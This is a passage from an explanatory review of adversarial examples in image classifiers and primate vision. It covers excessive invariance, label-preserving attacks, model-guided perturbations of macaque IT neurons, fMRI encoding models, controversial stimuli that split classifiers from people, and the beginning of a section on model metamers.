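| Change allowed | Digits that people relabelled | Standard network agrees with the new label | Five robust networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
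| Any change to a small number of pixels | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Up to 0.3 for every pixel | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Up to 0.4 for every pixel | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

In all three tests, the standard network agreed with people more often than any robust network did. Some of the robust networks had not been trained against the kind or size of change tested, and the middle row rests on only about 21 digits. But the researchers also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. The hand-made changes were more effective at the larger limit, where they gave 88% of the digits a new label.

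The designers of one network had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people would say that label no longer fits.

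A network could achieve this by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Most pixels in these digits are nearly blank or nearly full ink, and a change of 0.4 can't move a blank or full pixel past the halfway point. Rounding would therefore undo most such changes, even when people could plainly see a new digit drawn in grey.

### Why no single budget fits

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the way a budget measures distance. Suppose a picture of a 3 is 4 units from the nearest picture that people would call a 5, and 6 units from a slightly shifted copy of itself. Training with a budget below 4 does not protect against misreading the shifted copy. A budget above 6 covers the copy but also trains the network to label the 5 as a 3. A budget between 4 and 6 has both problems.

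A distance measure would avoid the conflict if it always placed pictures of the same category closer together than pictures of different categories. But finding such a measure is as hard as the original task of labeling pictures, because a program could use it to label any new picture by copying the label of the nearest example.

Ordinary test scores do not reveal the problem because the test digits are as tidy as the training digits. The amount of ink, for example, is a fairly good clue to whether a digit in this collection is an 8, and it remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel. People know that an 8 can be thin or faint, but the collection has too few such digits for a network to learn this. After training on shifted and rotated digits, robust networks matched people's judgments more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than the standard network.

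The same conflict arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19, while a random pattern of the same length was imperceptible. A network whose label stayed the same under every change of that length would give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. They also cite an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255 and made a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, so both "cat" and "shower curtain" would be reasonable labels.

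In 2020, networks were not robust enough on photographs for anyone to measure this failure directly. Bartoldson and colleagues later found a possible sign of it in their training data. Their adversarial training attack changed one picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and training rewards a network for still calling such a picture a horse. They give only this example, so it is unclear how often this happens.

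### Pictures in which people lose the object

People may also stop recognising anything in a picture while a network keeps its original answer. In 2022, Ali Borji proposed making such pictures on purpose, but only sketched how people's accuracy would fall. Borji measured that accuracy in a pilot study with five people in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026).

The attack reverses both parts of the usual problem. It requires the perturbation to be at least a certain length and keeps the network's answer the same:

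minimise −log P(original label | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≥ ε.

At each step, the program changes the picture to raise the network's score for the original label. If the picture is still too close to the starting photograph, the program moves it farther away. The results resemble fooling images, except that each began as a photograph of the object in the network's label.

Borji applied this to CIFAR-10 photographs and a standard ResNet-18. People chose from the ten categories or answered "cannot tell", which counted as wrong. They also saw photographs with random noise of the same L2 length. Borji ran the same test, without the "cannot tell" option, on a second network that had not been used to make the pictures.

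| L2 length of change | Root-mean-square change (levels out of 255) | People, altered pictures | People, random noise | Second network, altered pictures | Second network, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 88% | 81% | 97% | 54% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% | 49% | 15% |

The ResNet-18 gave the original label for every altered picture in the table, with nearly 100% confidence. At the greatest length, only one of people's 12 answers was correct (8%), which is 92 points below the model. The sample is small, but people's accuracy declines too steeply overall for chance to explain it.

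Random noise reduced people's accuracy about as much, and the pilot was too small to detect a difference between the two. People's failure therefore needs no special explanation, since changes of this size would ruin most small photographs. Only the network's certainty is unusual. At the greatest length, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so by a majority standard the picture no longer has a right label, and the network is 100% accurate only when judged by the starting image's label.

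The second network did much better on the altered pictures than on random noise, which suggests that the pictures still contained some information about the original object. People may be unable to use that information, although their scores look lower than they would if everyone had to guess, because they could answer "cannot tell". With larger photographs from ImageNet, a second network gave the original label for only about a tenth of the pictures at a moderate setting, and for none at the highest. Borji reports that Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, with success rates of at least 80% on the network under attack and below 5% on others. The remaining signal in ordinary-sized photographs therefore seems to be specific to one network.

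Adversarial training did not help. One network that kept 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks still gave the original label for all of these pictures at the greatest length. Such training does not teach a network to change its label when the object has disappeared.

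## Recordings from the visual brain

Every result about people so far depends on their answers, which reflect what they saw, how they guessed, and how they understood the question. Recordings from monkeys avoid much of this problem because the animal has no question to answer. It looks at a dot while pictures appear and earns juice or water for keeping its eyes still. If an altered picture changes how its neurons fire, the alteration has affected how its visual system encodes the picture.

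Most of these experiments record from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the primate visual pathway that supports object recognition. Neurons there respond to complex features, and neurons in regions called face patches respond mainly to faces. IT corresponds loosely to the last layer of an artificial neural network before the step that produces category scores.

### Attacking neurons through a model

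Since nobody can compute gradients through a brain, experimenters attack a model of it. They show the animal hundreds or thousands of ordinary pictures and record how strongly each site responds. (A site is the spot that one electrode records from, and often includes several neurons.) They then run the same pictures through an image classifier and find weights that predict each site's response from the activity in one of the classifier's inner layers:

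predicted response = w · φ(x) + b,

where φ(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, w the list of weights and b a constant. Gradients can pass through this model to the pixels, so the experimenters can design changes that should raise or lower the response. They then show the altered pictures to the animal, often the next day.

A failed attack is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the neurons are robust or that the model is wrong. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity, since a better model might have found a more effective change.

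### Human faces altered to look like monkey faces

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to 22 face-patch neurons in one monkey, using about 1,000 pictures of objects. The model was only moderately accurate. The paper reports that the model explained about 40% of the variation in responses to new pictures, but also gives a correlation of 0.4, which would mean 16% without a correction for noise.

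The researchers used the model to alter human faces so that the predicted responses would match the neurons' average responses to monkey faces. They compared this "pattern" method with simpler ones, such as blending each face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces or with a monkey version made with an image generator. They also designed changes to fool 14 classifiers at once, much as Elsayed and colleagues had done with ten. The root-mean-square changes ranged from 14 to 28 levels out of 255. The researchers call a change of 14 levels barely perceptible.

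Two monkeys saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds each. A simple program learned to tell ordinary human faces from monkey faces with about 98% accuracy, using only the neurons' responses. It then classified the altered pictures. People recruited online saw the same kinds of picture for at least a second and chose between the two categories. The researchers also tried turning monkey faces and random noise into human faces.

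| Attempted change | Neural responses classified as the target | People choosing the target | Change that sways people half the time (levels) | Change that sways networks half the time (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 27 | 1.4 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% | 23 | 2.1 |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% | 8 | 73 |

The percentages are for the best method at the largest change, and the 8 is an extrapolation below the range tested.

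The neural results are less convincing than the human ones. Blur and other untargeted damage also made the program classify many monkey faces as human, so the 69% is weak evidence that the targeted changes worked. The 21% came from the image generator's changes, which scored 16% when flipped upside down. The pattern method scored 19%, and its flipped versions scored no more than 4%. The pattern method was also the best at making people see human faces as monkey faces, although its model came from a monkey's neurons. Untargeted damage changed at most 14% of people's answers in that direction.

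The attack on 14 classifiers had almost no effect on people or neurons. It was also not consistently more effective early in the neural response, which counts against the idea that such images briefly fool the brain before feedback corrects the error. But Yuan and colleagues counted only complete changes of category, so they could have missed a slight bias like the one in the paired-picture experiments.

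The researchers report thresholds more than 100 times lower for networks than for primates, but this ratio uses squared pixel changes. In ordinary pixel levels, the table shows that people needed changes 11 to 19 times as large as networks did. Even this probably overstates the difference, because the researchers could use the networks' own gradients but had to attack primates through a rough model.

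With noise, the order reverses. People saw a face after a small change, while the networks needed a change of more than 43 levels, the amount required to replace the noise with the nearest face. The attack had evidently missed this easier solution. The test was also harder for the networks, which had to classify the image as "human face" over 1,000 other categories, while people had only two options and tend to see faces in random patterns, as is well known.

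People and monkey neurons also agreed on which pictures worked, about as closely as differences between individuals allowed. Networks usually agreed less with either.

### Changes too small to notice

Yuan and colleagues used changes that people can see. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested changes with L2 lengths from 1 to 10, or root-mean-square changes of about 0.7 to 6.6 levels. For comparison, a change that turns a single black pixel white has an L2 length of 1.73.

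They defined a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = (1/σ) × average over x of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where r is the site's response and σ the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures. If a site's responses have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and the worst change moves them by 60 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of a network, whose activity has no natural scale.

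The researchers recorded from 21 IT sites in one monkey over six days. They began with a robust ResNet-50 linked to the sites by random weights. After each session, they retrained the model on the responses to the original and altered pictures, then used it to design the next day's attacks. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold. Random noise and blends with other pictures had much less effect, which may explain why neuroscientists had thought these neurons were insensitive to such small changes.

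Responses of units in a standard ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true difference between the robust networks and the IT sites may be larger, because the attacks on networks used exact gradients and the best of 100 attempts, while those on IT relied on an imperfect model.

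These neurons were much more robust than the units of a standard network, but no more robust than those of networks with adversarial training. This contradicts the common belief that biological vision is stable because its neurons are far more stable than the units in any current network. The evidence comes from one animal and compares single recording sites with single network units, not whole visual systems.

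A small change to a picture could also reverse a site's apparent preference. For 17 sites, the researchers altered pictures from the category that each site responded to least, which for one site was a kind of dog. On average, a change of length 4, or 2.6 levels, was enough to raise the response to that of the site's preferred category. At length 10, the sites fired 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. But the altered pictures usually did not look like those categories, so a neuron that responds most to faces among ordinary photographs is not necessarily a face detector.

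To test whether people could see the smallest changes, Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures for 100 milliseconds each and asked whether they were identical. People were right 51% of the time with changes of length 1, where guessing would give 50%. They were clearly paying attention, since they scored 97.4% when the pictures were obviously different. The changes that reversed a site's preference were several times larger and may have been visible.

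Perception seems stable even though the neurons behind it are so sensitive, which the researchers call an apparent paradox. They suggest that perception may be less robust than people think, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage.

Part of the paradox may come from attacking one site at a time. If a decision depends on the average of 100 sites, moving one site by two standard deviations shifts the average by only 0.02 of a site's standard deviation. But an attacker could target the average directly by pushing all the sites slightly in the same direction. Those small shifts would add up, just as small pixel changes do in a weighted sum. Changes that overrode what people saw in the nine-animal experiments were three times the size of the largest ones here, which fits the idea that changing a person's answer takes more than changing one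 site.

### Moving chosen neurons and sparing the rest

An attack on one site may also disturb its neighbours. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to change the activity of chosen IT sites without affecting the others. They ran six experiments on three macaques, usually with about ten sites at a time. On the first day, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. On the second day, they showed the monkeys new photographs with and without changes designed using the model.

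A target was a direction in the space of responses, such as "site 1 up, all others unchanged" or "sites 1, 4 and 7 up together". The researchers split each measured change into the part along that direction (the intended effect) and the remainder (the side effect). They divided the length of the remainder by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites, to make results from groups of different sizes comparable. One unit is a standard deviation of normal responses, and four units cover nearly the whole normal range. For example, if the target is one site out of ten, and that site rises by 3 units while the other nine rise by 1 each, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is √9/√9, or 1.

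The intended effect was typically 2.7 units. For single pictures, it was about 2.6 times as large as the side effect. Averaging over pictures raised this ratio to 4.9, because the side effects differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled out. In a simpler test with single target sites, one site that fired 54 to 294 times per second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. Two others rose to averages of 252 and 152, though the second was still within that site's normal range of 27 to 164.

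The model was better at ranking directions than at predicting the size of the effect. It predicted average shifts of about 4 to 10 units, depending on the direction, well above the measured shifts. Even the 2.7 may somewhat overstate the typical effect, because in three of the four experiments behind it, eight of the ten directions were the easiest of 637 according to the model.

The researchers give three possible reasons for the over-prediction: individual brains differ, the network may be a poor model of any of them, or there may have been too few recordings to link the network accurately to the sites. They simulated the third possibility by replacing the monkey with units from the same network. Even with a training set as large as ImageNet, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted, so a large shortfall can occur even when the underlying model is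 perfect.

The effect also held under conditions closer to ordinary viewing. The monkeys saw sequences of eight details from one scene, each for about 180 milliseconds, as if their gaze were moving around it. The shifts averaged 2.9 units, compared with 3.2 in the standard procedure. In the model, no single pattern worked for every picture, so using the method in real life would require computing a new change for each upcoming view.

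Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but this is their own visual impression. They did not test whether monkeys or people could detect the changes or would name the pictures differently. Their method limited the predicted side effects but did not limit the size of the pixel changes. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception.

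### Good predictions and poor control

Researchers usually judge a model of the visual brain by how well it predicts responses to new photographs. Many networks now score about equally well on this test but can differ greatly when researchers use them to control neurons.

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. They fitted both models to face-patch recordings from two macaques, and the two predicted responses to new photographs similarly well. For each of five reliable sites, they then used each model to make 11 versions of ten photographs, designed to raise the site's response in steps from low to high.

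In the first monkey, the actual responses had an average correlation of 0.855 with the intended steps for the robust model and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model tended to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard one tended to emphasise local textures such as hair and fur.

The result seems to hold more widely. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025), a conference abstract, describes the same test with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas. Most of the networks predicted responses about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones were consistently good at controlling them. These included a vision transformer, a self-attention network, so the advantage does not depend on the convolutional design.

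*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them badly. To predict well, the model only has to be right about natural images, whereas control means changing an image in the direction of the model's weights. Some features, especially fine detail, vary so little among natural images that the model can give them badly wrong weights without predicting noticeably worse.

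Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to feature A but not to feature B, so its true weights are (1, 0). Across photographs, A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has a standard deviation of 0.01. A model with weights (1, 5) is badly wrong about B, but its predictions still correlate at 0.999 with the neuron's responses because B hardly varies.

Suppose the model is used to change a picture by one unit in the direction it predicts will raise the response most. Nearly all the change goes into B, and the model predicts a rise of √26, or about 5.1, but the neuron's response rises by only 1/√26, or about 0.2. If a better model changes feature A by one unit, the bad model correctly predicts a rise of 1. Wang and colleagues report this pattern in real data. Some models that failed to control neurons could still predict which pictures made with other models would succeed.

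This helps explain why perturbations made with standard classifiers affect people little. These classifiers may respond strongly to kinds of variation that are rare in photographs and hardly affect neurons. Adversarial training penalises that sensitivity. However, the theory assumes a simple linear model and doesn't show that fine detail is the only thing standard networks get wrong.

### Testing models of the human brain

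In people, researchers usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains a very large number of neurons.

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) tested models of brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. The researchers fitted 14 networks, and several robust versions of ResNet-50, to existing scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 pictures, then attacked the models' predictions nearly two million times. Attacks with an L2 budget of 5, or 3.3 levels, could push a standard model's prediction for the face region far outside its expected range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had little effect.

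Changes made with one standard model hardly affected the others, even though all the models predicted the scans about equally well. Changes made with robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models. When the researchers allowed changes large enough to move each model's prediction by a fixed amount, the changes from robust models made a picture look more or less like a face, or turned people into background to raise the predicted response of the place region. The changes from standard models remained uninterpretable.

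These results are about models, because nobody in the study viewed the altered pictures in a scanner. McNeal and Ratan Murty treat sensitivity to invisible changes as a sign that a model differs from the brain. But Guo and colleagues found that real IT sites responded to changes people could barely detect, so an accurate model should have some of this sensitivity too. A voxel may still be steadier than a single site because it averages over so many neurons. The failure of the changes to transfer between models is better evidence against the standard models, since the direction that matters most differs between them and they can't all match the brain.

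Robust models may also be slightly worse at ordinary prediction. An earlier study by McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses*, found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on brain data. But *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that robust models seem to do better on pictures unlike those in the training set.

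### How human brains respond to adversarial images

*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) reports brain scans of three people, one of them a member of the research team, taken while they looked at 120 pictures. Forty were ordinary photographs. Another forty were the same photographs with slight noise added that made AlexNet label them wrongly. The other forty were fooling images, which looked like meaningless noise to people but which AlexNet put in the same categories as the photographs with more than 99% confidence.

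The researchers listed how different the brain's responses were for every pair of photographs, then did the same for each set of adversarial images. For example, a dog and a wolf might produce similar responses, and a dog and a car very different ones. A set of altered photographs that preserves these relations will have a similar list. The correlation between two lists shows how similarly the brain organises the two sets.

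In all five visual areas and all three people, brain responses to the altered photographs were closer to the responses to the originals than responses to the fooling images were. The brain's responses therefore followed what people saw rather than AlexNet's labels. This is evidence against a strong version of the shared-weakness view, which holds that adversarial images disturb the visual cortex much as they disturb a network's answer.

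AlexNet's inner layers, however, showed much the same pattern as the brain. The fooling images matched the originals better than the altered photographs did only in the last of its eight layers, which produces the labels. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between the network's inner activity and its answers, but their data also show that the brain and the network organise these images similarly until that last layer.

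The study does not rule out smaller effects. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, so the scans should also be very similar, and fMRI could easily miss changes in a few neurons. The analysis also did not test whether altering a photograph of a dog towards "bird" moved the brain's response slightly closer to its responses to birds. Such a shift would be the neural counterpart of the small biases in people's choices.

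### From a change in neurons to a change in what is seen

Changing the activity of IT neurons can change what an animal reports. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers electrically stimulated IT in two macaques and shifted their choices in directions that a model had predicted, though the model overestimated the effect. *Perceptography of face neurons* (Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of searching for image distortions that a monkey finds hard to tell apart from stimulation of its own cortex. These distortions suggest what the stimulation looks like to the animal.

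A change in IT may not be visible. Suppose a later stage of the brain adds up the activity of two sites to decide whether a picture shows a face. If a perturbation raises one by three units and lowers the other by three, the sum and the decision stay the same, even though both sites have changed greatly. Stimulation drives many neighbouring neurons together, which pictures normally don't, whereas Gaziv and colleagues designed their perturbations to leave most of the recorded sites alone. The two kinds of change might therefore affect perception very differently, even if they raised one site's firing equally.

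A perturbation could change what the animal sees without changing the recorded activity. The inferior temporal (IT) cortex has about 10 million neurons, and these experiments recorded from a few dozen sites at most.

Yuan and colleagues came closest to linking the two by testing the same kinds of picture on monkey neurons and on people, but the monkeys did not report what they saw. A more direct experiment would record from IT while the same animal classifies the altered pictures, with changes ranging from invisible to obvious. The researchers could then use a model to design pictures that alter the animal's choices, and retrain the model after each session, as Guo and colleagues did with single sites and propose doing with behaviour. If the choices changed with alterations about as small as those that change responses at single sites, primate vision would be less robust than it seems. If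 the choices held steady while those responses changed, something beyond those sites must be keeping the decision stable.

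## Images chosen to split models from one another and from people

Experimenters made most of the images so far by searching for a change that would alter a network's response, then checked whether people responded to it too. When people did, they must have had something in common with the network, though perhaps very little.

Suppose a person calls a picture a dog when feature A reaches 1, while a network does so when A + B reaches 1, where B is a feature that people ignore. An attacker starts from a picture with both features at 0 and follows the network's gradient, which raises A and B equally. Once both reach 1, the picture fools the person as well as the network. The network would also label a picture with A = 0 and B = 2 as a dog, but the person would not. An experimenter who only checks whether successful attacks also fool people may never find such a picture, so it helps to search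 directly for pictures on which the network and people disagree.

Agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence for a similar reason. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by the traces different cameras leave in photographs. Owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network could therefore agree with people on nearly every test photograph while relying on a clue people can't see.

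### How to make two models disagree

Golan and colleagues proposed testing models on controversial stimuli, which are images that lead two models to give confident, conflicting answers. The experimenter assigns category A to model 1 and category B to model 2, then searches for an image x with a high value of

score(x) = min{ P₁(A | x), P₂(B | x) }.

The score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so a high probability from one model can't make up for a low one from the other. For example, probabilities of 99% and 20% give a score of 0.20.

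This version assumes that a model can't detect both categories in one image. Golan and colleagues gave every model a separate yes-or-no output for each category, so a model could detect both a 3 and a 7 in the same scribble. They therefore needed a stricter score that falls when this happens, the smallest of P₁(A | x), 1 − P₁(B | x), P₂(B | x) and 1 − P₂(A | x).

Suppose the search produces an image that model 1 labels "3" with 97% confidence and model 2 labels "7" with 95% confidence. If viewers see a 3, model 2 has made a confident wrong prediction about them. If they see a 7, model 1 has, and if they see an 8 or no digit at all, both have. Kriegeskorte says in an interview for the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that his group usually finds all the current models wrong. Because people also disagree with one another, experimenters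 need many images and viewers, and a noise ceiling to compare the models with.

The method also avoids the argument over whether an altered cat is still a cat, because the experimenter only needs to record people's answers. Golan and colleagues treat an adversarial example as a special case of a controversial stimulus, in which the source of the true label replaces the second model.

Ideally, an experimenter would choose the images whose answers are expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, an approach called Bayesian optimal experimental design. Golan and colleagues judged this too difficult for large networks without strong assumptions, so they used their score as a shortcut. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte have since connected the two approaches in a review, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026).

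### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues wanted to compare two kinds of classifier. A discriminative classifier learns only which label goes with which picture. A generative one learns what the pictures in each category look like, then chooses the category most likely to have produced a new picture.

The researchers took nine classifiers of handwritten digits, which form 36 pairs, and generated up to 90 images for each pair, starting from random noise. Thirty people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, from 0% to 100%. This let them report two digits or none. The researchers scored each classifier by the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

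When both models were discriminative, the images were mostly meaningless to people, like fooling images that make two models give different wrong answers. One of these networks had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs, all labeled as non-digits, but it still classified meaningless patterns as digits with high confidence. When the researchers paired a discriminative model with a generative one, the image almost always looked like the digit the generative model classified it as.

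The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model called ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which has a separate network for each digit. The next best were a much simpler generative model that compares pixels with the training digits, a network that classifies an image by how well it can reconstruct it as each digit, and a network adversarially trained with L2-bounded perturbations. The other five models, all discriminative, did significantly worse. Using ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit, brought no improvement, so ABS's use of separate networks probably does not explain its success. However, ABS was worse than the discriminative models at predicting ratings of ordinary digits.

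The second experiment used seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs, and the second group saw a new batch of controversial images. JEM-20, a hybrid model trained both to label pictures and to estimate how probable they are, predicted people's ratings best overall. It has the same design as one of the discriminative networks it outperformed, but it also adjusts its input in 20 steps before classifying it, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

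Two adversarially trained classifiers came second, though on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from JEM-20. On ordinary photographs, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet was best. An accurate model of human vision should have led on both kinds of image, and no model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

Images that set JEM-20 against a classifier with adversarial training often looked like JEM-20's target, but others looked like the other model's target, both targets or neither. Reznik and colleagues, a team that includes Golan, report that people often couldn't recognise anything in images that set robust models against each other. They consider such unrecognisable images a less direct test of a model's category boundaries, because a classifier learns to tell categories apart but doesn't necessarily learn to detect when an image contains none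 of them.

The instructions also make the CIFAR-10 ratings harder to interpret. In pilot sessions, some people gave every unnatural image a zero for all ten categories, so the researchers told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects. The ratings may therefore reflect faint resemblances that people would not normally treat as objects.

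Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines quick discriminative processing with generative processing. The results fit this view but don't show that generative models will generally be more humanlike. The simple pixel-comparing model came second on digits and last on photographs. ABS reportedly can't handle CIFAR-10, so the models that came first on digits and on photographs were quite different. Each was tested on small, simple pictures.

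### Robust classifiers set against one another

Reznik and colleagues wanted images that people could categorise, so they searched through BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a category into a picture resembling those in ImageNet. They adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled the details of the picture and two controlled the mixture of categories. The search minimised

−log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x),

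which also favours images on which both models are confident. Probabilities of 90% and 90% give a penalty of 0.21, while 99% and 10% give 2.31. The researchers limited the 128 numbers to roughly the range on which BigGAN had trained, to keep the pictures from drifting too far from natural ones.

The four robust ImageNet classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two self-attention networks (ViT-B and Swin-L). All were trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The eight categories were four kinds of animal, such as lions and golden retrievers, and four kinds of vehicle, such as race cars and container ships. Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of categories and three pictures per combination gave 1,008 pictures. The researchers usually ran eight searches per combination and kept the three pictures that the two models classified differently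 with the most confidence, without asking anyone what the pictures looked like.

Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit. They chose between the two categories the models had been steered towards and marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. Every picture received ten judgements. All the pictures contained object-like forms, some easy to recognise and others hard to describe, but people mostly agreed on the answer.

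| Source of the prediction | Pictures | Share of people's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | The 504 pictures made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | The 504 pictures made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

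On the pictures that targeted each classifier, the majority answer among other people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. ResNet-101 matched 51.3% of people's choices, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%, and none of these rates differed reliably from chance (50%).

### How much the design decided in advance

Those four figures average 50%, almost inevitably, because the two targeted models gave opposite answers to every picture and the viewer had to choose one of them. Exactly one model therefore predicted the choice correctly each time, and the experiment could only measure how the correct predictions were divided between the models.

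Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a model could have done well. They replaced the participants with simulated viewers whose preferences followed one classifier's predictions, with enough randomness that they disagreed with one another as much as real people did. They repeated this for each classifier. The classifier the viewers followed matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices on the pictures targeting it. In the real experiment, a classifier that matched the average person's preferences would therefore have scored well above its three rivals, which would have averaged about 38%.

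The near-chance scores therefore show that none of the four models categorises these pictures as people do, but the models could still have something in common with human vision. Two models that each matched people on 95% of randomly chosen pictures would also score 50% on the pictures they disagreed on, provided they were right equally often.

People's uncertainty does not explain the failure. On pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the four models matched between 45.3% and 54.5% of choices. On answers that people marked as certain, the models matched between 48.0% and 52.6%, while the majority choice of the other people matched at least 92.6%. The average across the models had to be near 50% here too, but a humanlike model would have led the others even more clearly.

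A second measure, which also took confidence into account, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation between a model's preferences and a person's. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, both reliably above zero, while the two self-attention networks' scores did not differ reliably from zero. Predictions from other people's answers scored about 0.74 across the full set of pictures, so any resemblance between the convolutional networks and people was weak.

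### Seventeen models that no search had targeted

The 17 other classifiers are a better guide to how far robust models generally are from people, because the design did not fix their average. Their mean agreement with people was 67.3%. That is 17.3 points above chance, a little over half the 31.3 points for one person predicting another. Pairs of these classifiers agreed with each other on 67.2% of pictures, so they differed from one another about as much as they differed from people.

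The comparison is still somewhat biased against the models, because the search selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagreed, and the 17 models were robust classifiers with the same kind of training. There was no equivalent search for pictures on which people disagreed.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried something closer to that with digits. They used an image generator to make digits on the borderline between two categories for one classifier or a pair of them, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The researchers then fitted a personal model to each of 18 new people and made images meant to split pairs of them. These images split people between the two intended digits only about 3 percentage points more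 often than the earlier images did. When a pair split, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12 points more often. Personal models helped somewhat, but the researchers could not divide two people as reliably as Reznik and colleagues divided two classifiers.

Among the 17 robust classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's agreement with people and its size, accuracy on ordinary photographs or robustness. With so few models, they could have missed a moderate relation, but there is no sign that higher scores on robustness tests will bring models closer to people on pictures like these. This is consistent with the success of robust classifiers in steering people's choices, because steering requires only some shared features, such as feature A in the invented example.

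Reznik and colleagues point out that they tested only one kind of robustness, to changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. They also used existing models with different training methods, so they can't say whether a model's design caused its score. With only one trained copy of each model, they can't tell a weakness of the design from an accident of training. The forced choice is another limit, because viewers couldn't answer "neither", which the earlier digit experiment allowed. The experiment also used only eight of the 1,000 categories the classifiers had learned.

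### Pictures that look alike to a network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, examined networks one layer at a time to find where they depart from people, which a classifier's answers don't reveal. A model metamer is a synthetic image that a model represents almost exactly as it represents a given natural image. If a layer kept only the average of each pair of pixels, for example, it would represent (10, 30) and (20, 20) identically, and no later layer could recover the difference.

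Metamers test for what Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance, since a metamer may differ from the original in ways that people notice but that have little effect on the network. A metamer keeps the activity of a whole layer nearly the same, while Borji's altered photographs kept only the network's final answer the same.

To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a layer's activity *a* for a photograph. They then started from random noise and used gradient descent to reduce

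‖a − a′‖ / ‖a‖,

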